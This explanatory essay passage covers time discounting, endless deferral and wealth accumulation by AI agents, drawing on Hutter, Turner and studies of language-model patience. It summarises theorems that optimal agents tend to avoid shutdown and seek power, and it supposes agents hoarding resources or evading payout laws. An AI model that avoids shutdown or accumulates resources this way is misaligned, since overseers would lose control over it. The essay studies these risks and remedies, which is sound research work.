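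Hutter's example assumes that the agent knows the rule and doesn't discount. He expects AIXI to behave the same way once it has learned the rule. An agent that discounts with β = 0.99 would instead work for 11 days, take 121 off, and repeat.

Maximizing the long-run average reward also seems to help, but it doesn't limit how long the agent can put off its first holiday. If each stretch of work is one day longer than the last and the agent takes all the holiday it earns, its average reward approaches 1, which no plan can beat. Hutter points out that delaying the first holiday by any finite time doesn't lower this average.

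Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. But a horizon that moves with the agent can cause deferral by itself.

### Plans that stay consistent

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent is offered payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, one per step, and can collect only one. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next, and not at all about anything later. It prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. It then passes up 2/3 for 3/4 in the same way, and it never collects anything. An agent that instead discounts payoffs by a factor of β = 0.9 for each step of delay takes the third payoff.

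Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment only if the relative weights of future dates never change. If the agent weights year 10 twice as heavily as year 20 today, it must still do so in year 5. When the weights depend only on how far away a date is, the discount factor must be constant. A fixed end date also keeps plans consistent, but a planning window that slides forward does not. Small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors, do only limited harm.

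Consistency alone doesn't prevent deferral, as the agent at the unbounded button showed. To guarantee a best plan, Lattimore and Hutter assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a remaining reward for each plan that shrinks to zero over time. Without discounting, these assumptions are too weak. In their example, each plan collects at most one payoff, so it meets the assumptions, but no plan is best. The agent needs something like Brinkhuis's uniform limit condition, which requires a single date after which no plan has much left to collect.

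Many game-playing programs also use a sliding window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

### Keeping options open

A patient agent may also gather resources because they are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. The same three rewards can be assigned to the states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest in only two. In the other four, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a thousand other final states, it would avoid shutdown under almost every assignment.

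Turner and colleagues prove that agents of this kind tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. They prove a similar result for every discount rate, but it requires a closer match between the agent's options than most environments provide. They also conjecture that agents that barely discount the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

These theorems assume finitely many states and an agent that acts optimally. They also weight every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The first assumption matters most here because a best policy exists when states and actions are finite. The agent therefore keeps its options open until it can reach the state it wants, then goes there. An agent with a growing cake, however, can always get a larger one by waiting. The theorems therefore give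 a reason to expect patient agents to gather resources, but not to expect that they will never use them.

### Training that ends

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Developers usually divide training into episodes that end, and they often discount later rewards too. With a discount factor of β = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value.

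An agent that never pressed the unbounded button would score zero in every episode, so training would steer it towards pressing. But it might learn a rule that works only in training. If episodes last 100 steps and the agent sees a countdown, it can learn to press when the countdown reaches zero. The same agent might wait forever in an environment with no countdown.

Trained agents can also save too little. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) simulated two learners that started with jobs and equal savings, then had opposite luck in finding work. Both consumed more than a fully rational agent would when their savings were high enough, but the learner with more past unemployment cut back sharply when savings were low.

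A deadline can lead agents to delay for a long time and then act. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies "labour games", in which a group must do a certain number of units of work before a deadline. An agent incurs a small penalty for each unit it does, and every agent incurs a larger penalty if the group fails. An agent that doesn't know the others' incentives gains by waiting, because someone else may do the work. If 5 units are needed in 20 steps and nobody else helps, an agent willing to do all 5 waits for 15 steps and then works until the deadline.

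When two agents are each willing to do all the work, each one's first action signals to the other that it is willing to work. Suppose 10 units of work remain and 10 steps are left. Both agents do one unit, stop until four steps are left, and then finish the remaining eight units together. Schiavone and colleagues prove that agents following these rules complete every successful game at the last possible moment.

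In one experiment, researchers trained four agents by reinforcement learning, two of which would do the whole job if necessary. Within 10,000 practice games, the group learned to finish just before the deadline. The two willing agents each did about half the work, and the two weaker agents did very little. When the researchers cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the weaker agents contributed more.

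Schiavone and colleagues conclude that without a hard deadline the agents would put the work off forever. In their model, the penalty for failure comes only at the deadline, so without a deadline it never comes. A small penalty for each step the job remained unfinished would give the agents a reason to start.

The labour game also shows that discounting doesn't always reduce delay. It makes an agent want rewards sooner, but also makes it want to put off losses. At β = 0.9, a unit of work that counts as a loss of 1 if done today counts as a loss of only 0.9 if the agent leaves it until the next step.

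### How patient language models seem

Researchers have given language models, the systems behind chatbots, the same questions they use to measure human patience. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) asked each of seven models 100 times how much money in one year or in ten would be as good as $100 today. The typical model's answers were $105 for one year and $259 for ten. Across all the study's profiles, 53 of which were for countries, the medians were $200 and $1,000.

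Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report yearly discount factors above 1 for several models, but the answers in their table don't support this. No model's median request was above $110 for a one-year delay or below $150 for a ten-year delay, so their formula gives a factor of at most about 0.97. A request for $105 may not reveal patience, because anyone who can invest at 5% should ask for that amount however impatient they are.

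*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 27-question test that offers a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. It fits the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt) and finds k below 0.005 for models and about 0.013 for people. If t is in days, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 for the models.

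Some AI models choose a larger reward even when it will arrive after they need it. In one test, Qwen3-4B, a small model, could take $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When it needed the money within one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time, but it chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. The order of the options largely determined its choice, so the errors reflected inattention to the deadline more than patience. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

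Measured patience also changes easily. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that prompts emphasizing the future led reasoning models to choose later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen's choices by altering its internal activity, multiplying the odds of a long-term answer by up to 3.4. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't fit any normal pattern of discounting. An agent may also look impatient because it didn't think ahead, so *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates discounting and limited planning separately.

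AI models' financial advice looks extremely patient. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected requests for financial advice from about 950 US adults, put them to GPT-5.2, and simulated people who followed its answers throughout their lives. A standard model of saving fits the advice best with γ = 5.3 and β = 1.034, and a β above 1 means that next year's utility counts for more than this year's. The estimates of β were 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Over 98% of the withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at most 4% of savings.

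GPT-5.2's estimated discount factor is above 1, but this doesn't lead to endless deferral because the estimated curvature of utility is high. For a cake that grows by 5% a year, the estimates make βR^(1−γ) about 0.84, which satisfies the impatience condition. An immortal agent with these preferences would eat 3.3% of its cake each year. The estimates may not describe GPT-5.2's own preferences. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that it may set high savings targets because people tend to save less than advisers tell them to. A more detailed prompt lowered the estimate of β to 0.99.

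### The worry about agents that only save

None of these experiments shows an AI agent that defers forever. The worry is about a future in which AI agents control much of the world's wealth, and it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Competition favours the agents that save the most.
2. These agents' values are close to linear in resources.
3. No end date binds them.
4. They choose step by step, always keeping the best option still available.

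On this argument, patient AI agents never spend what they accumulate on anything of value. One of its assumptions is that returns stay above the agents' combined discount and hazard rates, which is doubtful over long periods because growth tends to slow.

### Who ends up owning the capital

The economic case for the first premise goes back to Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving. He conjectured that if people discount at different rates, society will eventually divide into thrifty people who have everything they want and others who live at subsistence level. In 1980 Robert Becker proved a version in which people can't borrow against their future wages. In his model, the most patient households own all the capital in the long run, and everyone else lives on wages.

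But the patient households in this model do consume. Suppose they discount at 1% a year, other households discount at 3%, and the population is constant. Capital builds up until it earns only 1%. At that return, the less patient households have no reason to hold capital. The patient ones have no reason to add to theirs, so they consume all the income from it.

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI could stop returns from falling like this. Extra capital earns less today partly because it needs workers to use it. If machines could do all the work, the return could stay high however much capital there was, and wealth would become increasingly concentrated among those who started with the most and saved the most. Trammell and Patel propose steeply progressive taxes on capital. They write about human owners, but the same arithmetic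 would apply to AI agents that owned property.

Even with a constant return, the agent that ends up with most of the wealth may consume a great deal. Suppose two agents with γ = 1 start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One discounts at 3% and the other at 0.1%. After about 161 years, the more patient agent owns 99% of their combined wealth. It spends only 0.1% of its wealth each year, but by then that is more than twice its initial wealth.

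An agent that spent nothing would eventually overtake them both. If two agents earn the same return and one of them spends a fixed share of its wealth each year, its wealth falls to half the other's after a time that depends only on that share:

| Share spent each year | Years until it has half as much wealth as an agent that spends nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 |
| 2.4% | 29 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |

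Skill at investing can make up for some spending. An agent that earns 6% a year can spend about 0.9% of its wealth each year and still keep pace with one that earns 5% and spends nothing. Competition favours the agents whose wealth grows fastest, and that growth depends on their returns as well as how much they save.

The first premise also depends on agents keeping what they earn. An agent that manages money for people has to pay it out when they ask, and one that refused would soon lose its clients. The clients' patience therefore matters more than the agent's own.

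### Saving to spend looks like saving forever

Competition favours agents whose wealth grows faster, whatever they will eventually do with it. Suppose one agent will spend everything in year 1,000 and another will never spend anything. If they start with the same wealth and earn the same return, their accounts are identical for 999 years, so competition can't favour one over the other during that time.

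Agents drop out as they spend their wealth, so over time those with wealth left are increasingly the ones that wait very long or forever. The wealth spent along the way can still do some good. If agents holding half of all wealth spend it in year 500, that half has bought something of value, which someone who looked only at the remaining savers would miss.

Whether an unspent stock is wasted also depends on whose values count. An agent that had come to value a large stock for its own sake would benefit from it every day without spending any, but people who had hoped it would be used for something else might still think it wasted.

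### Whether the winners would have linear values

The evidence on whether AI agents' values are close to linear is mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All were risk-averse, though moving an option to a different place on the list could change how much a model valued it. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok, however, found that models mostly chose the option with the highest expected value in lotteries. Risk aversion can also differ from curvature over time, so neither study settles the question.

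Competition may work against agents with linear utility. Suppose agents can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth on a gamble that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An agent with linear utility bets everything each time, because that maximizes its expected wealth. It has a 0.6% chance of having any wealth left after ten bets. An agent with logarithmic utility bets 20% each time, and its wealth grows by about 2% per bet, the fastest long-run growth possible in this game.

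If the same curvature governs both risk-taking and saving, the agents that win at such bets have γ = 1, and they have a best plan at any positive discount rate. The premises about saving and linear values therefore conflict when growth is risky. They conflict less if agents can spread their wealth over many independent bets, because a linear agent that did so would rarely lose everything.

### End dates and step-by-step choice

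Most AI agents today work on tasks that end, and developers regularly replace the models that run them, but the wealth these agents manage may still have no end date. A company could use thousands of short-lived agents one after another and keep reinvesting the proceeds, just as successive trustees can run a perpetual trust.

The premise about step-by-step choice describes a mistake that an agent able to outcompete everyone else might well notice. There would still be no best date to consume, but the agent would have a reason to bind itself to some date, or at least to follow a plan it has made. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the two-step window could do neither, because it saw only one step beyond the present. Short-sighted agents are therefore the most likely to make the mistake, and they seem unlikely to win a long competition in saving.

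Endless deferral is most worrying in agents that own their wealth, earn steady returns, and were trained by a process that rewarded accumulation but never spending. Such agents might never have learned when to stop saving.

### Designing agents that stop waiting

Developers could give agents short horizons, but that limits what the agents can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that an agent with a discount factor of β = 0.95 plans only about 20 steps ahead, and that whatever the horizon, some task requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. If agents compete for wealth, one with this discount factor and logarithmic utility would spend 5% of its wealth a year, and after 14 years it would have about half as much as an agent that spent nothing.

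The kind of short horizon also matters, because a planning window that slides forward with time can itself cause deferral. A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to gain power either. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might instead seek power that is useful soon.

An agent with a satiable goal, such as consuming 10 units a year, can start consuming as soon as its stock can support that rate. But if it could lose part of the stock, each extra unit it saves makes its supply a little safer, so it may keep accumulating a reserve it never uses. If it doesn't, agents with unlimited goals will take whatever it leaves. The developers would also have to make sure the agent had no other goal that was unlimited, even one with very little weight, as the monument builder example showed.

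Making agents risk-averse looks more practical, since Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to closely match a chosen level of risk aversion. But a more risk-averse agent's wealth typically grows more slowly. In the betting game above, an agent with γ = 2 would stake about 10% of its wealth on each bet, compared with 20% for an agent with γ = 1, and after about 136 bets it would typically have half as much.

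*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models on written descriptions of a risk-averse character, aiming to make deals with AI systems possible. As a side effect, the models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That might make them wait less, but the paper treats it as a safety concern and advises against relying on this training as a safeguard until researchers understand such effects.

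The most direct remedy for deferral is a commitment to spend. An agent that has to pay out 1% of its wealth each year can't put off all spending, but after 69 years it has half the wealth of a rival that spends nothing. A law that required the same payout from everyone would remove that disadvantage, as the 5% rule does among American foundations. Agents might evade such a law by moving to another country or by paying the money to other agents that save it, much as a foundation can pay into a donor-advised fund.

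An agent could instead commit to spending everything on a fixed date. This doesn't put it at a competitive disadvantage before that date, but the temptation to wait one more year will be as strong then as ever, so the agent must be unable to undo the commitment. Until then, its accounts will look just like those of an agent that never intends to spend, so anyone relying on the promise would have to inspect whatever enforces it.
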